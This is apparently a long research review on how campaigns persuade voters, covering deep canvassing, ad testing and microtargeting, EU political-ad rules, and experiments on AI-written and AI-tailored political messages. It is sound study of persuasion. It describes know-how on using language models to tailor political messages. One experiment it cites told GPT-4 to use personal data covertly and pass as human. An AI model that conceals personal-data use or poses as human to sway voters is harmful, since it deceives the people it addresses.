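Kalla and Broockman argue that campaigns may put too little effort into turnout, and a rough calculation supports them. In a major election, one hundred turnout conversations get roughly three more people to vote. If 80% of them back the campaign's candidate, the net gain is 1.8 votes. One hundred persuasive conversations would convert 0.58 people, for a net gain of about 1.2 votes, since each switch also takes a vote from the opponent. The two estimates are too uncertain to rank with confidence, and a campaign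 can run out of supporters who need a reminder to vote.

### Deep canvassing

Some canvassers have changed minds on divisive issues through deep canvassing, which takes longer than ordinary canvassing, usually about ten minutes. The canvasser asks for the voter's opinion, listens without judging it and exchanges personal stories related to the issue.

Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested the method in Miami, where campaigners feared a backlash against a new law protecting transgender people from discrimination. Canvassers showed voters a video with arguments on both sides, then asked about a time when someone had judged them for being different. They encouraged voters to relate that experience to those of transgender people and ended by asking whether the conversation had changed their minds. The control group had a conversation about recycling.

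Voters who had the longer conversation rated transgender people about 10 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100, and they remained more accepting in every survey over the next three months. Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The first two surveys showed no effect on support for the law. The researchers suspected that many people in the control group did not know the word "transgender", so they added a definition to the question. In the next survey, six weeks after the visits, the treatment group was 0.36 points more supportive on a seven-point scale. The gap was about the same after participants had watched an attack ad, and it was 0.30 points at three months.

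Later experiments found smaller effects. Kalla and Broockman (2019) worked with seven organisations that had never tried the method, as reported in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*. In Tennessee and two parts of California, conversations about unauthorised immigrants shifted an index of attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, half the effect in Miami. The change lasted at least four and a half months, through a midterm campaign in which President Trump spoke constantly about immigration. On average, the share of pro-immigrant policies that people strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%, but the share they supported at all rose by only 2.2 points. This suggests that part of the gain came from people who already leaned towards supporting these policies.

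A second experiment, on attitudes to transgender people in four other cities, also produced a shift of 0.08 standard deviations. A third, by phone, produced a shift of 0.04. Both effects were still present after a month, when the surveys ended.

Most attempts at a deep canvass never become a conversation. In Miami, 27% of the people on the list (501 of 1,825) came to the door. The later experiments reached 30% and 22% at the door and 19% by phone. In the immigration experiment, about 70% of those who answered finished the full conversation. If 30% of a list comes to the door and strong support rises by 4 points among them, the gain across the list is 1.2 points. An ordinary campaign may gain less, because everyone on these lists had already agreed to take part in surveys.

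### Does listening persuade?

In a second type of visit in the immigration experiment, canvassers made the same arguments and corrected the same misconceptions but did not exchange stories. These visits lasted about 5 minutes instead of 11 and had no detectable effect. The longer visits included both storytelling and sympathetic listening, so the comparison could not show which of these mattered.

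Santoro and colleagues (2025), in *Listen for a change*, tested storytelling and listening separately. Professional canvassers held ten-minute video conversations about unauthorised immigration with 1,485 Americans. The researchers randomly decided whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, independently, whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgement. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy views, and the effect was still present five weeks later. Listening made people think better of the canvasser and consider the subject more carefully, but it did not make the story more persuasive.

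This fits the earlier experiment on transgender people, in which canvassers who only showed a video of a stranger's story did as well as those who also traded stories of their own. If the story itself changes minds, a human listener may not be essential. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues found small effects when a language model led the conversation.

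### Which kind of canvassing should AI have to beat?

"More persuasive than canvassing" can be a very low standard or quite a high one, depending on when the canvassing happens and how soon its effect is measured. In the last weeks of a general election, a short visit on behalf of a candidate gains perhaps half a point among the people who answer the door. An AI could easily beat that in a study held months before the vote that asks for opinions minutes after the chat. But early canvassing measured within days has gained nearly 6 points in some races, so a chatbot that gains 4 points under those conditions has not beaten it.

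On an issue such as immigration, it matters even more which kind of human conversation AI is compared with. An AI that shifts attitudes by 0.05 standard deviations would look better than the five-minute visit with arguments alone and worse than the full deep canvass. The deep canvass is the right standard for what skilled people can do, and the best way to test AI against that standard would be a direct contest with professional canvassers. The five-minute visit may be closer to what a campaign would do without AI. Neither comparison provides much evidence about votes for candidates, which the deep-canvassing experiments did not measure.

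A chatbot that reminds supporters to vote needs a separate comparison, with volunteer calls, letters and plain text messages. A text already raises turnout by about 0.2 percentage points without any conversation. To add to that, the chatbot would have to get enough people to reply and raise turnout enough among those who do.

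## How much do targeting and message testing add to an ordinary ad?

A campaign with several ads can test them all and run the best one everywhere, or it can show different voters the ads that suit them. Neither requires AI, so a well-run campaign may already benefit from both. Testing probably helps in most races. Matching ads to voters worked well in one careful experiment on policy issues, but a simulation using tests of real campaign ads suggests that the benefit is usually small.

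### When is it worth showing people different ads?

Suppose two candidates, Smith and Jones, each have one ad about jobs and one about health care. Half of each candidate's audience is young and half is old. The table gives invented effects for each ad, in percentage points.

| | Younger voters | Older voters | Whole audience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smith's jobs ad | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Smith's health ad | 3 | 1 | 2 |
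| Jones's jobs ad | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Jones's health ad | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Younger voters are easier for Smith to persuade, but the jobs ad works better in both age groups. Smith should therefore show it to everyone, for an average effect of 3 points, and targeting by age would add nothing. Jones's best single ad is also the jobs ad, which averages 2.5 points. But showing the jobs ad to younger voters and the health ad to older ones would raise Jones's average to (4 + 3) / 2 = 3.5 points, a gain of 40%.

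Smith could still use the age data if there were only enough money to reach half the audience. Spending it all on younger voters would move each person reached by 4 points instead of 3. When a group responds more strongly to ads in general, that is a reason to advertise to that group, but not to show it a different ad. Hewitt and colleagues, for example, found somewhat larger average effects on independents than on partisans in their archive of campaign ad tests.

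### Errors in the data

Jones also needs to know who is young and who is old. If the campaign mislabels a share *e* of each group, those people see the wrong ad, and the average effect becomes 3.5 − 2.5*e*. Mislabelling a fifth of voters would cut the gain from 1 point to half a point. If the campaign mislabelled two-fifths, Jones would do no better than by showing everyone the jobs ad.

Age is fairly easy to get right because many voter files include it, but other traits are harder. *Commercial Voter Files and the Study of U.S. Politics* (Pew Research Center, 2018) compared five data firms' records with what members of Pew's survey panel had said about themselves. The firms' estimates of party preference were right for roughly two-thirds of people. With that accuracy, Jones's gain would be less than 0.2 points.

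Data about online audiences can be inaccurate. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) checked more than 90 ready-made audiences from 19 data brokers. Buying an audience raised the chance of finding someone with the desired trait by between 0% and 77% compared with choosing people at random. If 30% of the population has the trait, only 53% of the purchased audience would have it even at the top of that range. The study looked at commercial audiences rather than elections, but political advertisers can buy from the same kind of broker.

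In the example, an ad shown to the wrong group still does a little good, but in practice it can do harm, a risk that a general message avoids. In survey experiments for *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity*, Hersh and Schaffner (2013) found that voters who received an appeal aimed at a group they did not belong to thought less of the candidate, and that this penalty was large enough to cancel the benefit of targeting.

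### Matching ads to voters on two policies

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of matching in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. They compared matching with what a campaign could do instead, which few earlier studies had done. They made video ads for two proposals: the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, and universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

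In the first phase, with more than 23,000 participants, a control group read basic information about a policy, and each of the other groups watched one ad for it. The researchers estimated each ad's effect by comparing its group with the control group. They then trained a machine-learning model to predict how the effects varied with people's characteristics, such as party, ideology, age and moral values. They could use the model to pick the ad with the largest predicted effect for any new person.

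More than 5,000 new participants took part in the second phase. A control group again received only the information, while the others saw one of three things:

- the ad that had performed best overall in the first phase
- an ad chosen at random
- the ad that the model picked for them

The ad that scores highest in a test has usually benefited from luck, as have the model's matches, so their first results exaggerate how good they are. Testing them again on new people removed this advantage.

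Matched ads were more persuasive than both alternatives. Ads matched on a single characteristic were about 70% more persuasive than the best single ad, according to MIT News. If the best single ad raised support for a policy by 3 points, matching would raise it by about 5. But most of the advantage came from only one of the policies. Matching helped less in a further experiment, where the researchers used the model to decide which policy to discuss with each person.

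Matching on two, three or four characteristics did no better than matching on one. The extra characteristics may have added little information, because people's party already predicts much of their ideology and moral values. The model may also have had too little data. If 500 people watch an ad, dividing them by party into three groups leaves about 167 in each, but dividing them by four characteristics with three levels each leaves about six in each of 81 groups. Even a model that pools data from similar groups can't estimate well how an ad affects people with a rare combination of traits from so few viewers.

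A campaign would face the same shortage of data, so it may not matter in practice which explanation is right. In this experiment, a campaign that knew one thing about each person and had tested its ads properly could get nearly all the benefit. This contradicts the popular idea that a campaign gains more power with every fact it learns about a voter.

The 70% figure is probably too high for most election campaigns. The researchers knew participants' characteristics from the survey and could guarantee that each person watched the chosen ad. They also studied ads about policies, where one argument may appeal to conservatives and another to liberals. Ads for a candidate may differ less in whom they persuade, which would leave a campaign less to gain from targeting.

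*Quantifying the persuasive impact of ad-targeting* (Tappin, 2024) presented a later project that used hundreds of experiments on ads that American campaigns had paid for. The researchers estimated how the ads' effects differed between groups of voters, then simulated what a campaign could gain by exploiting those differences. The gain was small, and perhaps negligible given how campaigns currently operate. This is the better guide to an ordinary American campaign, although it is a simulation and not a trial of targeted ads. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no advantage in having a language model write for each recipient over using the model's best general message.

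### Matching ads to personality

Much of the fear of microtargeting comes from the idea that campaigns can exploit people's personalities. Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm, became notorious for using Facebook data to write messages for voters in the 2016 US election. The best-known evidence that such methods work is *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), in which Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran three experiments that reached more than 3.5 million people on Facebook.

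Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers selected them by the pages they had liked. They knew from earlier data which pages were popular with extraverts and which with introverts. In the largest experiment, they advertised a beauty retailer to women in both groups. Each group received both a loud, sociable version of the ad and a quiet, reserved one. Women who saw the version that matched their predicted personality were about 1.5 times as likely to buy something as women who saw the other version. A second experiment matched ads for a crossword app to openness to new experiences, and a third advertised a game to introverts.

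The 50% increase sounds large because purchases were so rare. The beauty ads reached about 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 women, so the increase amounts to roughly 50 extra purchases per million people reached. That may be worthwhile for a shop, but the experiments measured only clicks and purchases, and buying a lipstick after seeing an ad is very different from changing one's vote. As *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* notes, Matz and colleagues never claimed that advertisers could successfully target every individual.

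Studies of political ads tailored to personality have weaker outcome measures. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested in three studies whether a warning popup protects people from these ads. The tailored ads kept their advantage despite the warning. However, that advantage was measured by participants' ratings of how persuasive the ads were, and people can find an ad persuasive without changing their minds, especially if they already agree with it.

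Targeting can also give an advantage that is reliable but too small to matter. Stafford's *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* discusses a study of personalised political ads in which the choice of ad made far more difference than whether it matched the viewer's personality. A campaign in that position should look for a better ad before profiling voters.

### Different ads reach different people

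Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) challenged the Facebook experiments in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*. Matz and colleagues had chosen the audience for each ad but had not randomly assigned individual women to see one version or the other. Facebook's algorithm selected who in the audience saw each ad. If it showed the matched ads to women who were already more likely to buy, those ads would have sold more even if personality made no difference.

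The problem affects almost any comparison of two ads on a social media platform, even if the ads have the same audience, budget and dates. The algorithm makes a separate prediction for each ad and then learns from the early responses.

Suppose each ad reaches 10,000 people. Some of them click on ads often and the rest seldom do.

| | Frequent clickers reached | Their click rate | Others reached | Their click rate | Overall click rate |
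| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ad A | 2,000 | 4% | 8,000 | 1% | 1.6% |
| Ad B | 8,000 | 3% | 2,000 | 0.5% | 2.5% |

Ad A works better on both frequent clickers and everyone else, but Ad B gets more clicks overall because the algorithm mostly showed it to frequent clickers. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. The advertiser can't detect it from the overall results. Comparing people of the same age and sex would help only if those traits distinguished frequent clickers from everyone else.

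Platforms offer split tests, which randomly divide an audience in two and assign a different ad to each half. These tests don't reliably show which ad is more persuasive, because the algorithm still chooses who in each half sees the ad, and it may choose different kinds of people for each one. Comparing each ad with its own control group doesn't fully solve this problem. Each comparison can give a sound estimate of the ad's effect on the people who received it, but if the two ads reached different kinds of people, the difference between the estimates doesn't show which ad is more persuasive.

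One remedy is to compare everyone in the two randomly assigned halves, whether or not they saw the ad, as Aggarwal and colleagues did with turnout. This method is sound but requires very large samples. When comparing two ads, it also measures the combined effect of each ad and its delivery. A campaign deciding which ad to buy may want that, since it will have to use the same algorithm later, but a researcher who wants to know whether personality matching persuades people needs to separate the two effects. The simplest way is to show the ads in a survey, where the researcher decides who sees which ad, though people no longer see the ads in a natural setting.

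Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's algorithm was highly unlikely to explain their results. The pattern of the results partly supports them. The advantage depended on whether the ad matched its audience, whereas an algorithm that had simply found better customers for the sociable ad should have improved its results among introverts as well as extraverts. But the algorithm chose viewers separately for each combination of ad and audience, so it could have favoured the matched ads in both groups. This would be a strange coincidence across several experiments, so some real effect of matching is plausible. Without random assignment, though, the size of the increase is unreliable and doesn't justify multiplying a political ad's effect by 1.5.

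### What does testing add?

Choosing the single best ad to show everyone is simpler than matching ads to people, and the evidence on it comes from real campaigns. After allowing for random error in each test, Hewitt and colleagues found that the standard deviation of ads' effects ranged from 0.3 points in the presidential race to 1.5 points in the 2018 races. On average, across measures of vote choice and candidate favourability, the standard deviation was about half the mean effect, so ads were commonly 50% better or worse than average.

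If the effects follow a bell curve with that spread, the best of five ads will typically be about 60% more persuasive than the average ad, and the best of ten about 80% more. An AI-written ad that beat the average campaign ad by 60% would therefore only match the ad a campaign would choose after a perfect test of five.

Real tests measure an ad's effect with some error. The campaigns in the archive showed each presidential ad to an average of 717 people. Suppose people's answers about their vote, on a scale from 0 to 100, typically differ by 20 points from what their party and other traits would predict. The random error in an ad's average score is then about 20/√717 = 0.75 points, more than twice the true spread of 0.3. The winning ad will often score highest partly by chance, and picking it captures little more than a third of the gain available from a perfect test. Testing helps candidates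 in less prominent races most, because the true spread is larger. In the 2018 races it was 1.5 points, and an equally precise test would capture about nine-tenths of the available gain.

To find out how much a campaign should spend on testing, Hewitt and colleagues simulated a typical Senate race. They assumed that:

- without testing, advertising costs $200 per net vote
- producing an ad costs $15,000
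- each participant in a test costs $2.50
- the spread of ad effects is about half the average effect

Under these assumptions, campaigns with media budgets of $500,000 to $5 million should spend 10% to 13% of that on making and testing alternative ads. At $5 million, this would pay for making 20 ads and testing each on about 5,000 people, far more people per ad than the campaigns in the archive used.

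| Media budget | Net votes without testing | Net votes with testing | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | 5,000 | 6,581 | 32% |
| $5 million | 25,000 | 40,197 | 61% |

These totals already subtract the cost of the tests. The larger campaign gains more in percentage terms because it can afford to test more ads on more people, and it then shows the best-performing ad to a larger audience. Hewitt and colleagues therefore worry that testing increases the influence of money on elections.

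The simulated gains are probably somewhat too high, for three reasons. On vote choice alone, the spread in both sets of 2020 races was closer to 40% of the average effect than to 50%. For the 2020 races below the presidency, the data were compatible with no difference between ads. The simulation also assumes that effects shrink by the same proportion outside the survey, so an ad that is 50% better in the test is still 50% better on television. Campaigns rely on this assumption too, but Hewitt and colleagues know of no test of it. It could fail if some ads have strong immediate effects that fade quickly while the effects of others last.

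Some evidence suggests that test results hold up over time. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed studies that had tested the same policy ads twice, six months apart, and found that the ads that did better the first time also tended to do better the second. A campaign can therefore reasonably expect an ad that wins a test in August to remain a good choice in October, even if its advantage shrinks.

### Can experts pick the best ad without a test?

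Testing is more valuable because people who work in politics are poor at predicting which messages will persuade. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of 172 written messages on 21 political issues in survey experiments, and asked more than 1,500 political practitioners to predict which would do best. The practitioners did barely better than chance, and members of the public did almost as well as the practitioners.

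General rules are not much help either. Research assistants working with Hewitt and colleagues recorded features of each ad in the archive, including whether it attacked the opponent, gave new facts, aimed to make viewers angry or featured ordinary people. The researchers then checked whether any feature went with larger effects in all the elections they studied. Only one of 39 checks gave a consistent result. "Pushier" ads, which told viewers more forcefully what to think, made people view the candidate more favourably in both sets of 2020 races, but the pattern did not hold for vote choice. Features that predicted success in 2018 often failed to do so in 2020.

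Campaigns had thought the ads in the archive good enough to produce and test, so these results don't mean that any ad is as good as any other. Practitioners may be good at rejecting terrible ideas, but once they have a handful of reasonable ads, choosing by instinct is not much better than choosing at random. So the randomly chosen ad in the experiment by Tappin and colleagues is a fair stand-in for what a campaign without a testing budget would run.

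### Targeting in Europe

Nearly all of this evidence is American. When a race has only two serious candidates, an ad usually has to move a voter across a wide political divide to change their vote. In a country with many parties, a voter may be choosing between two or three that are quite similar, and a message about one issue might be enough to decide their vote.

*Measuring effects of issue-based microtargeted messages on vote likelihood* presents a small Dutch field experiment as the first test of microtargeting's effectiveness in Europe. Receiving a microtargeted message increased vote likelihood, though this may not translate into votes. The targeting itself may not have caused the increase, because a general message from the same party might have done as well. The experiment was also meant to illustrate how to measure such effects, so it is weak evidence about their size.

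The law now limits how much European campaigns can use these methods. BMZ Digital (2024) reported that national regulators were rarely responsible for political microtargeting, which went largely unchecked. It also described how hard it is to define microtargeting broadly enough to cover real political activity without restricting free speech or making the rules too cumbersome to apply.

The European Union's regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Anyone who uses personal data to target or deliver online political ads must collect the data from the person concerned and get their explicit consent to use it for political advertising. The regulation forbids profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion or ethnicity, even with consent. It also forbids using personal data to target people known to be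 at least a year below voting age. These limits apply to delivery algorithms as well as the advertiser's choice of audience.

These rules exclude much of the American approach. A party can't buy a file of strangers' details, estimate their political views and upload the list. In practice, parties have even fewer options, because Google no longer carries most political ads in the EU, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would stop carrying political, electoral and social-issue ads there that October.

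For a European party, the best existing method is therefore more likely to be a well-tested general message, spread through newspapers, leaflets, unpaid posts, canvassers and, where national law allows it, broadcasters. That might be easier for an AI to beat than a tested and targeted American ad. But the limits on personal data apply whether a person or a language model writes the ad, so a party could not avoid them by having AI tailor its paid online ads.

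## Does AI write or tailor campaign messages better than existing methods?

If a campaign uses a language model only to write its ads, the ads still go to the same voters through the same platforms, so any gain has to come from messages that are more persuasive, better matched to their readers or cheaper to produce. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, models wrote short political texts about as persuasively as people did, and giving a model personal data about each reader usually made its texts little or no more persuasive. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these results are better evidence about which uses of AI help than about how well the latest model writes.

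### AI against political consultants

In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with eight consultants from American firms who write political messages for a living. The consultants and the model received almost the same instruction: write fewer than 200 words to persuade a reader of a stated position. The positions were for and against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that US elections are rigged. In late 2023, 4,955 Americans gave their opinions on these issues. Some had first read three messages, either all by consultants or all by GPT-4, while a control group had read nothing.

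On average, GPT-4's messages moved opinion more than the consultants' did, by 3.0 points for messages supporting a position and 2.4 points for messages opposing one. But nearly all of this advantage came from right-wing messages.

| What the message argued | GPT-4's advantage over the consultants, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Elections are rigged | 4.1 |
| Deportations are a good solution | 3.4 |
| Vaccine mandates are a bad response to pandemics | 6.3 |
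| Elections are not rigged | 0.9 |
| Deportations are a bad solution | −0.1 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics | 1.5 |

All eight consultants were Democrats. Their right-wing messages were about as long as their left-wing ones, so they don't seem to have tried less hard, but they may simply be bad at arguing for things they oppose. A Republican campaign would hire Republicans, so the top three rows are weak evidence about what it would gain from AI. In the bottom three rows, where the consultants agreed with what they were writing, AI did about as well as they did. Its average advantage was 0.8 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

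The consultants may also have been below their best. They normally work in teams, sometimes for weeks, and few of them write 200-word arguments for a living. Each position had only three consultant messages, and nobody tested them first to find the strongest. Still, for a candidate who can't afford a consultant, AI messages that match a consultant's would be a considerable improvement.

The researchers also told GPT-4 to write in the style of a Democrat or a Republican without naming the party. Messages in the style of the reader's own party were no more persuasive on average than GPT-4's ordinary messages. One reason may be that the imitation was poor, since readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time. Readers also struggled to tell which messages AI had written. About 22% of people who read AI messages thought an AI had written them, compared with 25% of people who read the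 consultants' messages.

### Do larger models write more persuasive messages?

If GPT-4 could match a consultant, a larger model might do much better. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested the effect of size with 24 models, from one with 70 million parameters to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Parameters are the values a model adjusts during training, and their number is the usual measure of its size. The models wrote 720 messages on ten policy issues. In spring 2024, nearly 26,000 American adults were shown one of these messages, a message by a human researcher, or no message.

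A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns. The estimated effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or 2.9 points (1.26 × ln 10) for each tenfold increase in size. Going from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion would add 2.9 points, and adding another 2.9 would take 700 billion.

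Even that may be too optimistic, because a curve that levelled off sooner fitted the data slightly better and predicted a gain of less than 1 point from increasing a model from 300 billion parameters to 3 trillion. Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were already about as persuasive as the two commercial models, and no model significantly outperformed the human researchers.

The likely explanation is that small models often failed at the basic task, writing messages that were incoherent, off the subject or didn't argue for the assigned side. The largest models already had perfect scores on these points, so they couldn't improve on them. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the results, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. They also gave all the openly available models the same extra training in following instructions, so their results are about model size. A developer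 who trained a model specifically to persuade might make it more persuasive.

Persuasive effects varied more between messages than between the models that wrote them. After Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for model size and issue, the standard deviation was 3.4 points between messages and 1.0 point between models. A campaign would probably gain more by asking one good model for several messages and testing them than by paying for a better model.

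### Writing a different message for every reader

A language model can write a different version of an ad for each voter, while a human team can write only a few. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reports a July 2023 experiment in which Hackenburg and Margetts tested whether tailoring messages this way makes them more persuasive.

Each of the 8,587 participants answered questions about ten characteristics, including age, religion, occupation, party and interest in politics. Software then inserted some of the answers into a request to GPT-4, which wrote about 200 words for that person on the spot. The instructions told GPT-4 to use the data without mentioning it and to pass as human. Participants were in one of four groups:

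- a control group that read nothing
- a group that read an untargeted message, which GPT-4 wrote without any personal data
- a group whose messages drew on one, three, five, seven or nine of their real characteristics
- a group whose messages drew on false characteristics

The table gives the effect of each kind of message compared with the control group, in percentage points.

| Issue | Untargeted | Tailored to real data | Tailored to false data |
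| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| All four issues | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

The largest effect in the experiment, 12 points, came from untargeted messages. Tailored messages did significantly worse on China and NATO, and on the other two issues the difference could easily be chance. Across all four issues, the published p-value implies that tailoring changed the effect by between about −3.6 and 0.8 points, which is consistent with a small benefit but not a large one.

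More data didn't help either, as each extra characteristic added 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Tappin and colleagues had found much the same when they matched existing ads to people, except that in their experiment the first characteristic did help.

Hackenburg and Margetts called the untargeted version the "best message", but GPT-4 wrote it in response to a simple request and nobody compared it with alternatives, so tailoring failed to beat a fairly weak baseline. They suggest that the most convincing arguments on these issues may be the same for almost everyone. Another possibility is that the tailored messages relied on inaccurate stereotypes of what groups such as 60-year-old Republican women believe, and so may not have appealed to actual members of those groups. If so, a better model might do better.

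### Why other studies found a benefit

In Hackenburg and Margetts's study, the untargeted message on NATO was more persuasive than messages tailored using either real or false data. The messages based on real data had an effect of 5.6 points, compared with 1.0 for those based on false data. This gap mostly showed that bad tailoring does harm, but without the untargeted message for comparison, it would have looked like a large benefit from tailoring.

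Much of the evidence for AI tailoring comes from comparing messages that suit the recipient with messages that don't. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite British political ads from Facebook. Each ad had one version for people high in the personality trait of openness to experience (roughly, an appetite for the new over the familiar) and one for people low in it. About 800 people then rated ten of each model's ads. They rated ChatGPT's ads slightly higher when the ads suited their personality, while the result for GPT-3 narrowly missed statistical significance. The experiment had no neutral version, so it can't show whether a matched ad does better than a general one.

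The other difficulty is the reliance on ratings. Simchon and colleagues calculated that good matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000, but they counted people as persuaded if they rated an ad above 3 out of 5 for persuasiveness. They did not measure participants' views before and after. They defend ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between rated persuasiveness and people's attitudes or intentions. That correlation is real but too weak for estimating votes from ratings. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of how chatbots adapt to their users, treats ratings and changes of attitude as separate outcomes for this reason. It cites experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's style changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

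Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found the same gap between ratings and behaviour. In seven small experiments with 1,788 people, ChatGPT and GPT-3 wrote phone ads for extraverts and introverts, climate speeches for people with different moral values, and other matched messages. Matching had a significant benefit in 20 of 33 tests. In the strictest political test, each person read only one climate speech. Liberals gave higher ratings to a speech about fairness and conservatives to one about loyalty, but matching had no clear effect on how much they said they would donate to the politician.

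Only the last of the seven experiments compared personalised ads with general ones, and it was about shopping. People said they would pay $117 more for a weekend in Rome after reading an ad written for their personality than after reading a general one. The ads for Nike trainers showed no significant difference. A holiday can mean museums to one person and nightclubs to another, so a writer can tailor an ad for it more than an ad for a shoe. Political issues may also differ in how much they allow tailoring.

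Teeny and Matz replied to Hackenburg and Margetts that demographic facts were too crude for tailoring, so the null result was to be expected. Hackenburg and Margetts (*Reply to Teeny and Matz*, 2024) answered that party, age and race strongly shape political attitudes and are the data campaigns actually have. They agreed that richer data or better methods might produce a benefit. For measuring uplift, Hackenburg and Margetts have the stronger argument. A campaign seldom has its voters' answers to a personality questionnaire, so it would have to guess their traits from other data, and the false-data results suggest that wrong guesses can make messages less persuasive.

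A more recent study avoided both problems by including general messages and measuring donations of real money. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) had GPT-4.5 and human writers compose short social media posts asking for donations to charity. Some posts were general, some were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different person. About 650 people in each of two experiments decided how much of a 10-cent bonus to donate.

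The AI's posts raised slightly more money than the human-written ones in both experiments. Tailoring helped only in the second experiment, while in the first, posts tailored to the wrong person did worse. The human writers were behavioural science students and graduates in one experiment and members of the public in the other, so a professional fundraiser might have done better. Ten cents is also very little to give up. Still, these experiments are better evidence for tailoring than any of the rating studies.

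### Tailoring when the AI can argue back

Personal data might be more useful in a conversation, where the model can change its approach as it learns how someone responds. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared four approaches in two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on what schools should teach. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view in one of these ways:

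- a single general message
- a single message tailored to the participant
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions to help participants find their own reasons to change their minds

The first three approaches did about equally well, with most effects between 2.5 and 4 points. The interview was often the weakest and had no clear effect on views about immigration. Willingness to vote for a candidate who held the AI's position shifted by similar amounts. The researchers had expected each approach to be more effective than the one before it.

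Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences as small as about 1.5 to 2 points between approaches. That is precise for an experiment of this kind, but if a general message moves people by 3 points, tailoring could improve it by a third and the experiment might not detect it. The texts may help explain why tailoring made so little difference. When the researchers summarised the main argument of each message and conversation, the arguments were much the same in all four groups. GPT-4 had adapted its wording and manner more than its arguments. A person who rejects an argument about border security may well reject it again when it is put in friendlier words.

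The best-known evidence that personal data helps an AI persuade people in conversation has weakened since its publication. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people spend about ten minutes debating topics such as school uniforms. Participants argued a randomly assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some of the human and AI opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and party.

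The researchers measured how far people moved towards their opponent's side. People who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data had 81% higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human without such data. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with the data was more persuasive 64% of the time. GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 22%, which could have been due to chance. Having the data did not make humans detectably more persuasive.

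GPT-4 clearly beat humans only when it had personal data, but showing that the data made the difference requires directly comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original article reported a significant difference in that comparison, with a p-value of 0.04. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected the p-value to 0.07 in *Author Correction*, citing a calculation error. Personal data raised the odds by an estimated 49%, with an interval from −3% to 128%.

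The experiment had only 150 debates for each kind of opponent, too few to tell whether giving GPT-4 the data helps a lot or not at all. GPT-4's writing also looked very similar with and without the data, at least in features such as length, tone and use of logic, so it isn't clear what the data would have added.

### AI-written ads on real platforms

Campaigns are using more AI-generated content and do not always disclose it, according to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026). Increased use does not show that the content persuades anyone. Tests on real platforms could provide evidence on this, but the large ones so far come from general advertising and measure how people respond to the ad rather than what they think afterwards.

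The biggest study is Meta's own. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. The advertiser can run up to five versions at once, and Facebook's delivery system favours whichever performs best.

AdLlama is a model trained to write ads that people click on. Researchers first collected pairs of past ads that differed only in their text and trained a scoring model to predict which ad in each pair had got more clicks. They then trained AdLlama to write text that scored well. In early 2024, they randomly gave nearly 35,000 American advertisers either AdLlama or an older model that imitated examples of good ads. Over ten weeks, the advertisers with AdLlama got 6.7% more clicks per showing than those with the older model.

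The experiment compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much better AI is than a human copywriter. Meta also didn't hold delivery constant, so AdLlama's versions may have reached people who click more often. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions, which gave the delivery algorithm more to choose from. Random assignment makes the 6.7% a fair estimate of AdLlama's overall effect for an advertiser, but not of the effect of the wording alone.

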